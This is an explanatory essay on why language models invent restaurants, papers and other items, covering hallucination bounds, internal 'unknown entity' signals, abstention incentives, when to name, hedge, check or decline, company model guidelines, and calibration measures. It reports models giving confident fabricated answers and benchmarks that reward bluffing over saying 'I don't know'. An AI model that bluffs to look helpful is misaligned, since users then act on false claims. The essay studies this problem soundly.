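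A language model writes famous and obscure names in the same way, but with very different probabilities. After "the Eiffel", nearly all the probability goes to "Tower". For a restaurant in an unfamiliar town, the probability may be spread over dozens of words, and the model still has to pick one. The finished sentence doesn't show how the probability was spread. Even someone who could see the probabilities might misread them, because a wide spread can also mean that the town has many good restaurants.

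The model then writes a description that fits the name. After "The Old Boathouse", a likely continuation mentions fresh fish and a view of the water. Models do not always choose words in the order they write them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, chose the rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. A model might likewise choose a name before it starts the sentence.

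This account is inferred from how models produce text, but many known fabrications look like recombinations of real items. The Sacred Canyon of Humantay combined the names of two places, and most of the fabricated references that İlter confirmed combined parts of real publications. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Llama gave a title about algorithms for games, and DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods. All three titles are wrong, though each would suit a machine learning researcher. Each chatbot also named a different university and year.

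Kalai and colleagues' argument about why models invent facts applies to any program that learns to imitate a body of text, however it writes. Writing one piece at a time can lead a model into a sentence that has no true ending, but they reject this as the main cause, since people also produce one word at a time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) adds that invented facts were not a major problem with old models that chose each word based on the previous two, because those models mostly wrote gibberish.

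### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model that has learned its training text well must produce some falsehoods, even if every document in that text is true. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives a lower bound on how many falsehoods the model produces. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to cover questions and "I don't know" answers.

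The standard example is birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements. Of these, 800 concern well-known people whose birthdays appear several times each, and 200 concern people whose birthdays appear only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the text no longer contains that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same sources is much like the one removed, so about 20% of new statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

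A base model that imitates its training text faithfully will write about people whose birthdays never appeared in that text as often as similar text does. It has to guess each of these birthdays among 365 dates and will almost always be wrong. If such people account for about 20% of birthday statements, about 20% of the model's birthday statements will be false. Counting the birthdays that appeared exactly once in the training text shows roughly how many are missing.

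The 2025 theorem makes this exact for questions with a single right answer. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in the probabilities with which the model produces text, not in the confidence it expresses to a user. Kalai and colleagues show why ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays, s is 0.20 and E is 364. With a billion examples and no miscalibration, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model errs at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8%.

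The proof describes a simplified world in which every training statement is true, each fact has only one wording, and the right answers are random, so no pattern helps the model guess. Kalai and Vempala's original version also assumed that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, that each document contains at most one fact, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, the original bound no longer implies any errors once the training set is large enough. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), one-off facts, miscalibration and false statements were related broadly as the theory predicts, but the exact numbers varied a good deal with the model and the data. The 20% figure is therefore better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

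Recommended items fit these assumptions less well than birthdays do. Kalai and Vempala doubted that their bound explains invented papers, because a real paper's title usually appears in several places, such as the author's CV and indexes. They suggested that a model may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles. A village restaurant with a single web page is more like the birthday case, and its Monday opening hours are even more so. But a model asked for any good restaurant can choose a name it has seen often, which it can't do when asked for a particular person's birthday. The bound therefore doesn't give a minimum error rate for recommendations.

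Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result in the 2025 paper. Suppose half the names on a list are real and half are plausible inventions, and we sort them by counting a name as real if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when writing names is at least twice its error rate when sorting them, apart from small corrections and miscalibration. If the sorting is wrong for 10% of the list, then at least about 20% of the names the model writes will be false. A base model therefore can't reliably write only real names unless it can also tell them from invented ones. In the map test described earlier, GPT-4o-mini did little better than guessing when it had to tell real names from invented ones.

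### Why a model that can abstain escapes the bound

Assistants don't have to invent things. A program that looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never makes a false statement. The bound doesn't rule this out, because the program abstains far more often than the people who wrote the training text did. In the birthday example, a model that abstained on exactly the unfamiliar 20% would have a miscalibration of about 0.20, which would reduce the bound to about zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models".

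Post-training can make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's own tests on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. Developers can therefore teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right beats abstaining, so they propose deducting points for wrong answers. Their argument about incentives doesn't measure how many fabrications the incentives cause.

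### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

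Some features were active almost only for known items, and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four kinds of item. The feature for unknown items responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are altered titles of a famous film and a famous song. So the model can detect a slightly wrong name, at least when the real one is famous.

When the researchers then greatly strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it otherwise declined to discuss.

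Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads to a "can't answer" response is active by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan because his name suppresses the default. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the features for familiar names, so the default stays on and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

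This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper by other people. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. They think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though Claude couldn't confidently name any of his papers. When they suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer the Karpathy question too. A user who looked up the title would have found a real paper and noticed the mistake only by reading the list of authors.

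Requests for recommendations often combine a familiar name with an unfamiliar item, such as a little-known walk near a famous mountain. The mountain's name could switch off the model's default refusal, and the model would then have to name a walk. This is an inference, and Ferrando and colleagues' experiments can't confirm it because they excluded partly known items, those about which the model got only one fact right. Anthropic's evidence consists of a few closely studied examples, and its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

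Recommending also differs from these experiments in who supplies the name. The researchers included the name Michael Batkin in the question, so the model could react to it before answering. When a user asks for a restaurant, the model may have no name to react to until it writes one. Any sign that the name is unfamiliar might then come too late to prevent the recommendation.

### Signals that fail to stop the answer

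Research suggests that a language model can answer a question even when its internal activity marks the subject as unfamiliar. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated the two groups without error, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Strengthening the internal pattern that best separated the groups led to more fabrication, because that pattern was almost unrelated to the one that produces refusals. Many of the names were obviously invented, so separating the groups was easier than telling a real village restaurant from a plausible fake.

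For realistic questions about obscure facts, the internal signs are much less reliable. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) collected published results on how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most results fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Developers who want a useful assistant may be unwilling to lose that many.

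In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. They compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain, just before it wrote its first word. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). Components that push towards an answer mostly act early in the computation, while those that push towards abstention act later and are often too weak to overcome them. Making the abstention components a thousand times stronger didn't stop all the unsupported answers, but making the answering components ten times stronger nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions.

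This order is almost the reverse of Claude's, where refusal comes first and familiarity removes it. The studies used different models, questions and methods, so each description could be correct for the models it covers.

The known-entity and unknown-entity features also may not control the answer under normal conditions. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment with 400 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature as much as Ferrando and colleagues had, abstention rose from 33% to 79%, but this pushed the feature far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text. When they set it near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The feature can force a refusal, but it seems to have little effect on Gemma's normal refusals.

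Broader patterns of activity did better, though not consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the pattern for unfamiliar names into questions about familiar ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention between the two groups, but removing it from questions about unfamiliar ones eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) made models hesitate over simple questions by strengthening internal patterns for various kinds of doubt, including missing information. Che and Li's distinction applies here too, because strengthening a pattern can show that it affects an answer, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

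### Pressures that come with recommending

Most of these experiments asked for a single fact. People who want recommendations often ask for several items, and the model may not know that many. Suppose a user asks for ten restaurants and the model knows four, each with a 95% chance of being real. It adds six plausible names, each with a 20% chance of being real. On average, five of the ten restaurants will exist. Compared with a list of only the first four, the longer list adds an average of 1.2 real restaurants and 4.8 invented ones.

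A model may fill the list because articles that promise ten restaurants nearly always name ten, so stopping at four would be an unusual continuation. This is an inference. Ravikumar's catalogue audit used ten suggestions per user, so it can't show whether shorter lists would have contained fewer missing items. A direct test would be to request lists of three, ten and twenty items and look up the name in each position. If models pad their lists, the share of invented names should rise once the familiar ones run out.

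Users can also word a request as if a suitable item exists. "Which restaurant by the harbour has live jazz on Mondays?" makes it harder to answer that none does. Kalai and Vempala give the extreme example of the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which calls for the names of 15 elves that don't exist. They note that a base model is unlikely to continue with an admission of having no idea, because such retractions are rare in its training text.

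Researchers have tested this pressure on factual questions. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, an imaginary country, Gemma 2 2B usually named one. That model is small, but Nguyen and colleagues cite larger evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions with false premises. It seems fairly safe to extend these results to recommendations, although a user who asks for a restaurant with live jazz may be easier to correct than one who asks about an imaginary country, because the model can offer a real restaurant without the music.

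A third pressure favours concrete names. "Try the streets behind the harbour" may be the most honest answer, but it looks less helpful than "the Old Boathouse". Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of the safer "sometime in autumn", and that right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for vague answers. This is an observation and an argument, not an experimental result, and applying it to restaurants is an inference. If the people or programs that grade answers during post-training also prefer a definite name and don't look it up, training will strengthen the habit of giving one.

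Users could try to relieve all three pressures by asking for "up to ten, and fewer if you aren't sure they exist". The evidence that such wording works is mixed. Llama suggested far fewer missing businesses when Ravikumar's request referred to the catalogue. But in May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

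## Choosing whether to name, hedge, check or decline

Telling an assistant to answer only if it knows doesn't specify how sure it has to be. Suppose someone asks for a restaurant in a village an hour's drive away, and the assistant's best candidate is 70% likely to be real. The assistant can name it plainly, name it with a hedge (words or a number showing how sure the assistant is), look it up first, or decline. The best choice depends mainly on how bad a wasted drive would be for the user and how easily someone can check beforehand that the restaurant exists.

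### When naming an item pays

Let p be the chance that the item is real, b the benefit to the user if it is, and c the loss if it is not. Let declining be worth 0. On average, naming the item plainly is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c). For the distant restaurant, suppose that a good dinner is worth 10 and a wasted drive costs 40. The threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. At p = 0.7, naming the restaurant plainly is worth 7 − 12 = −5, so declining would be better.

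The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. If the restaurant were around the corner and the loss from a wasted walk were 5, the threshold would fall to one third, and naming the same 70% candidate would have an expected value of 5.5. An assistant that used the same threshold for both restaurants would name the distant one too readily or the near one too rarely.

The same arithmetic works for the claim that the restaurant is still open. It also works for the whole recommendation if p is the chance that all five claims are true.

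The value of 0 for declining is only a point to measure from, and declining can still leave the user worse off. If declining is worth d on some other scale, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(b + c). Declining but suggesting a useful map search might be worth 2, which raises the threshold to 0.84. A refusal that leaves a user hungry in a strange town might be worth −5, which lowers it to 0.7.

### The reject option and confidence targets

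The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow derived it for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads printed characters can reject an unclear one and leave it to a person. Chow showed that the best policy is to accept the most likely reading when its probability passes a fixed threshold and to reject the character otherwise. The threshold depends on the values assigned to a correct reading, an error and a rejection. If these are b, −c and 0, the threshold is c/(b + c).

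Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for tests of language models, as a way to stop rewarding guesses. The instructions would state a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Dividing the restaurant's benefit and loss by 10 gives 1 and 4, and 4 is 0.8/0.2, so the restaurant's threshold of 0.8 is also its confidence target. A target of 0.5 carries a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 0.9 carries a penalty of 9. At a target of 0 the marking is the usual kind, under which a model should always guess. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

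They want the instructions to state the target because a model can't take into account a penalty that the instructions leave out. Without that information, a cautious model scores higher under harsh marking and a bold one scores higher under lenient marking. Stating the penalty could in principle let a single model do best at every target.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers has had little effect on ordinary models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with prompts stating penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be correct. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would average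 −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

Training can make a model more responsive to a user's accuracy target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow a target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Both studies used questions with a known right answer, so neither shows how a model would treat a target when recommending restaurants.

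### What a check or a hedge is worth

Chow's rule, as applied so far, covers only naming and declining, and both are poor options for the distant restaurant. The assistant can also make an existence check by looking the place up in a map, search engine, catalogue or registry before naming it. Suppose the waiting time and computing count as a loss of 1. Alternatively, the assistant can name the restaurant with a hedge that leads the user to phone before setting out, which counts as a loss of 2 for the user. The table is based on the assumption that the phone call always shows whether the restaurant exists.

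| Option | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Name it plainly | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | −5 |
| Decline | | 0 |
| Perfect check, then name it if it passes | 0.7 × 10 − 1 | 6 |
| Check that passes 95% of real and 10% of invented places | 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.10 × 40 − 1 | 4.45 |
| Hedge, and every user phones | 0.7 × 10 − 2 | 5 |
| Hedge, and half of users phone | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) | 0 |

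A quick and perfect check is the best option here, as it is for any p between 0.1 and 0.975. It beats declining when p is above 0.1, because the chance of a good dinner then outweighs the effort of the lookup. It beats plain naming when p is below 0.975, which means the chance of an invented place is above 1/40. The traveller in Peru faced the same comparison, with a dollar's worth of checking against a $160 journey. An assistant that has such a check should use it throughout this range, so the 0.8 threshold has no effect on what it does.

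The imperfect check is better than both declining and plain naming over a narrower range, from about 37% to 96%. It rejects 5% of real restaurants, so the user misses some good dinners, and it accepts 10% of invented ones, which is worse because each of those mistakes loses 40. An actual check may have very different error rates, especially for a village restaurant with no website.

The assistant should name a restaurant without hedging if it passes the check, and leave it out if it fails. Of every 1,000 such candidates, 695 would pass, and 665 of those would be real, so a pass raises p from 0.70 to about 0.96. Phoning is then not worth the user's trouble, because it is worthwhile only when p is below 0.95. A fail lowers p to about 0.11, which is too low to justify even a hedged suggestion.

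A hedge has value only if it changes what the user does. If nobody phones the restaurant, the hedge is worth −5, the same as plain naming, however honest the wording. It breaks even if half of users phone, and is worth nearly as much as a perfect check if they all do. It beats the imperfect check only if about 95% phone. Whether an assistant should rely on hedges therefore depends largely on how people respond to them.

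### A paper and a surgeon

Suppose a writer asks an assistant for a paper that supports a claim. A real paper would save the writer 5 units of effort, a false citation under the writer's name would do 45 units of harm, and the paper the assistant has in mind has a 60% chance of existing. Naming it from memory has an expected value of −15, and would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 90%. The assistant could instead look the paper up in a catalogue and name it only if it is listed. If the lookup takes negligible effort, recognises 90% of real papers and wrongly accepts 2% of invented ones, the expected value rises to 2.34.

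Information that takes no effort to get can't make the best available choice worse, because the assistant can always ignore it. So an assistant that can search a catalogue with almost no effort has no good reason to supply a reference from memory. The search confirms only that the paper exists, so the writer still has to read it to learn whether it supports the claim.

With a medical specialist, a false claim that a surgeon exists may do less harm than a false claim that the surgeon treats the patient's condition. A patient who tries to book an invented surgeon soon finds out. If the right surgeon is worth 50 and the wasted effort is a loss of 20, the threshold for the existence claim is 0.29. A patient who sees a real surgeon who doesn't treat their condition could lose months and remain untreated. If that loss is 950, the threshold for the claim about treatment is 0.95.

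Suppose the register confirms the surgeon's name and licence, but there is only an 85% chance that this surgeon treats the condition. Recommending the surgeon without a hedge is worth 42.5 − 142.5 = −100. If the patient calls the practice first, which subtracts 5, the recommendation is worth 42.5 − 5 = 37.5. The assistant should state the surgeon's registration plainly and hedge about whether the surgeon treats the condition. A general warning that the answer may contain mistakes would not tell the patient what to ask on the phone.

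### Why lists are riskier

If an assistant invents 12% of the restaurants it suggests, close to the lowest rate in Ravikumar's Yelp test, each suggestion is 88% likely to be real. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so the assistant could name any one of them plainly. But if the user asks for ten and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are real is only about 28% (0.88^10).

How much this matters depends on what the user does with the list. Someone who picks one restaurant at random still faces a 12% risk. The list helps a user who treats three restaurants on the same street as alternatives, because the chance that all three are invented is less than 0.2%. It is more of a problem when the user acts on every item, as with an itinerary or a bibliography. One missing stop can leave a traveller without a bed, and one false reference can lead readers to distrust the other nine.

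If one invented item would spoil the whole list, the assistant should apply the threshold to the chance that every item is real. For a ten-item list to have an 80% chance of being entirely real, each item needs about a 97.8% chance. At 88% each, even a two-item list falls short, with a 77% chance that both are real.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model may invent most of a list for a town it knows little about and almost nothing for a town it knows well. For the same average error rate, perfect lists are then more common than the 28% expected under independence, and flawed lists contain more errors on average. Checking also becomes more useful, because one or two failed lookups can show that the rest of the list needs checking too.

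The rule also helps decide how long a list should be. In the previous section, a user asks for ten restaurants when the model has four that are each 95% likely to be real and six that are each 20% likely. If the benefit and loss are the same as for the distant restaurant, each of the four is worth 7.5 and each of the six is worth −30. A list of the four would be worth 30, and a list of all ten would be worth −150. The assistant should give the four and explain why it stopped there.

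### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, dated 29 October 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for the harbour restaurant with live jazz on Mondays may contain such a premise, since there may be no such restaurant.

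These principles call for candour about doubt, but they don't specify how much doubt should stop an assistant from naming a restaurant. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The values in the restaurant example fall in the same order if every user who receives a hedged answer phones first.

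| Outcome, in OpenAI's 2025 order | Value for the distant restaurant |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 10 |
| Hedged right answer | 8 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −40 |

An assistant can't use a ranking of outcomes alone to decide when to answer. If a wasted trip counted as a loss of 5 instead of 40, the five outcomes would stay in the same order, but the threshold for naming would fall from 0.8 to one third. The assistant also has to choose before it knows which outcome it will get, so it needs the probabilities and the sizes of the gains and losses.

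The 2025 version covered some of this in words. It advised models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour, and to be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm. This is close to the result in the restaurant example, where a hedge that doesn't affect the user's plans has no value. It also told models to use tools to become more certain where appropriate, and to express doubt in ordinary language by default rather than in percentages.

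OpenAI distinguished between familiar and unfamiliar facts with a pair of examples about MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", OpenAI recommended that the model say it is not sure and tell the user to run a dedicated tool. It counted a wrong hash introduced with "I believe" as a violation, and a wrong hash given without any qualification as a worse one. A made-up hash has practically no chance of being right, so it is not worth offering even with a hedge. The same is true of an obscure restaurant whose name the model has assembled from likely words.

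OpenAI has since replaced that version, so the ranking is evidence of its thinking in 2025, not of its current rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them philosophically and practically similar. But he was judging the document as a whole, so his comparison doesn't establish that OpenAI kept this ranking.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says unhelpfulness has real downsides and isn't a safe default, which corresponds to counting b as well as c. It doesn't rank answering confidently, hedging and not answering. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the latest revision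 has, if anything, widened the gap. On uncertainty, both companies leave the model to judge the main quantity, the user's loss from a mistake.

### Do higher stakes raise the standard for asserting something?

Under the decision rule, the larger the possible loss, the more confident an assistant must be before it names an item plainly. Philosophers have a related dispute about whether evidence that entitles a speaker to assert "the restaurant is open" when little depends on it can be too weak when a lot does.

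Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a speaker should assert only what the speaker knows, and that high probability is not enough. Suppose a lottery with a million tickets has been drawn but the result has not been announced. If a friend going only by the odds tells you flatly that your ticket did not win, the assertion is improper, even though it is almost certainly true. You would be entitled to object that the friend didn't know that. On this view, the same standard applies whatever the stakes.

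Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that stakes affect knowledge itself. In his main example, Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday and sees long queues. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she considers coming back the next day. Stanley holds that she knows the bank will be open if she has no bills coming due, but not if she has to pay in a cheque before an important bill falls due, even though her memory is the same. Combined with Williamson's rule, this means that higher stakes raise the standard for assertion.

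Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reached a similar position, first in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), from the principle that someone who knows a thing has strong enough grounds to act on it. In one of their cases, a stranger at a Boston station says that the train makes all the small stops. That is good enough for a passenger who is going to the end of the line and only asked out of curiosity. Another passenger, whose career depends on reaching one of the small stops, should ask someone else before boarding. If that passenger can't reasonably act on the stranger's word, then by this principle the passenger doesn't know that the train stops there.

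Williamson's defenders can explain the same cases without changing the standard. In *Contextualism, Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and Knowledge of Knowledge* (2005), Williamson suggested that when a lot is at stake, it can be reasonable to want more than knowledge before acting, such as knowing that one knows. Hannah may know that the bank will be open and still be wise to go inside and ask.

An assistant complicates these examples because it bears none of the loss. Stanley considered a similar case, in which Hannah, whose bill is still due, phones an acquaintance who needs nothing from the bank. He was there two weeks ago and tells her it was open, but Hannah concludes that he doesn't really know. If only the speaker's own stakes mattered, he would know, and so would an assistant, which loses nothing if it is wrong. Stanley's answer was that Hannah really wants to know whether the acquaintance's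 evidence would be good enough for someone in her position. This is surely the right question for an assistant, since the user is the one who will act on the answer.

A 70% chance is too low for knowledge on any of these views, so the dispute doesn't affect what an assistant may say flatly about the distant restaurant. It matters for claims backed by good evidence, such as a departure time from a timetable that is 97% likely to be current. If the loss from a missed flight would be 99 times the value of the bus ride, the threshold under the decision rule is 0.99, so the assistant shouldn't give the time without a warning. Stanley, Fantl and McGrath could say that the traveller doesn't know when the bus leaves. Williamson could allow the plain statement but would still have good reason to recommend confirming it. Either way, the useful reply tells the traveller to check the time with the bus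 company.

The decision rule and the knowledge norm can also conflict. Williamson describes shouting "That is your train" to someone with only moments to catch it, when the speaker merely thinks it probably is. He counts this as breaking the norm for a good reason. Similarly, a 70% chance that the restaurant around the corner exists makes it well worth mentioning, but the assistant doesn't know that it exists. An assistant usually has time to say "I think there's a place called the Old Forge", which keeps the benefit and asserts only what the evidence supports. The decision rule is better suited to choosing whether to mention an item, and the knowledge norm to choosing how to phrase it.

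### When the assistant does not know the stakes

The most serious practical objection to the rule is that c depends on the user's situation, which an assistant seldom knows. The same request for a restaurant could come from someone who lives next door or from someone planning to drive there with an elderly parent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem for tests, writing that penalties would ideally reflect real harms but that this is "impractical" because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the group of users. They propose that tests state a target openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, but a user asking for a restaurant rarely states one.

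An easy check removes much of the difficulty. At p = 0.7 and b = 10, the imperfect check in the table is better than naming or declining for any loss between 5 and about 188. The assistant doesn't need to know whether a wasted journey would mean a loss of 10 or 150 for this user, because it should check in both cases. The objection is much stronger when no check is available. The threshold for naming is then 0.5 for a loss of 10 and about 0.94 for a loss of 150, so the assistant should name a 70% candidate in the first case but not in the second.

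Without a check, the assistant could use the average loss, but a few large losses can raise the average sharply. Suppose nine users in ten would lose 5 from a wasted trip and the tenth would lose 355. The average loss is 40, so plain naming again scores −5 and the assistant should decline. Declining protects the tenth user, but the other nine would have gained 5.5 each from hearing the name.

The assistant could ask how far the user would travel, then name the restaurant to the nine and decline for the tenth. If the time and annoyance of the question count as a loss of 1, this approach is worth 3.95 on average. OpenAI gave similar advice in 2025, telling models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model asked for popular colleges in Rochester should assume New York, say so, and offer to switch. If it is shown a blurry photograph of a pill bottle,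 it should ask for the name of the medicine. The request often indicates the stakes too. A user who mentions a two-hour drive or a guest with coeliac disease has already told the assistant most of what it needs to know.

A hedge can do better than a question because users can weigh their own stakes, so the assistant has to convey p but doesn't need to learn c. Suppose the assistant says it isn't sure the place exists and suggests phoning before a long drive. The nine users nearby can reasonably skip the call and gain 5.5 each, while the tenth can phone and gain 5. The average is 5.45, which is more than if everyone phoned and only a little less than with a perfect check.

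This division of labour has a precedent in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of error. They need more evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decisions to the people who face the consequences. Those people may want to use the same hypothesis for different purposes.

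Jeffrey's reply suits an assistant that has already found a candidate, but the assistant must still weigh the stakes when deciding which candidates to mention and how long to search for better ones. A user given 50 hedged restaurants won't have time to check them all. The reply also depends on the reported probability being right. Phoning about the distant restaurant is worthwhile only when the chance that it is real is below 95%. If an assistant gives 97% when the real chance is 70%, a careful user will set out without phoning and lose 5 on average.

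## Calibrated confidence and hedges that readers can use

Someone deciding whether to phone a recommended restaurant before a long drive needs to know how likely it is that the restaurant exists. An assistant's stated confidence helps only if it is about right and the user can tell which claim it covers.

### Calibration on five restaurants

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if its claims turn out true as often as that confidence implies. For example, 80% of the restaurants it gives an 80% chance of existing should exist. A single restaurant either exists or doesn't, so researchers have to test calibration on many claims.

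The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups claims by stated confidence. It takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of claims that were true, then averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

expected calibration error = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

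Suppose three assistants each estimate the chance that the same five restaurants exist, and only three of the restaurants are real.

| Restaurant | Real? | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Mill | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Anchor | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Blue Door | No | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Old Forge | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Old Boathouse | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
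| Expected calibration error | | 0.18 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Assistant A gave 0.9 confidence to three restaurants, two of them real, and 0.6 to two restaurants, one of them real. The gaps between its confidence and the fraction that were real are 0.233 and 0.1, so its calibration error is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18. Its squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.27.

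Assistant B is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the restaurants are real, but its numbers don't help users decide which ones to phone. Yona and colleagues (2026) use the same example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. Assistant C has the worst calibration error but by far the most useful numbers. Its confidence was too low for real restaurants and too high for fake ones. A developer could correct this by stretching C's scale, but no adjustment would make B's numbers informative. C has the best Brier score because that score measures discrimination as well as calibration.

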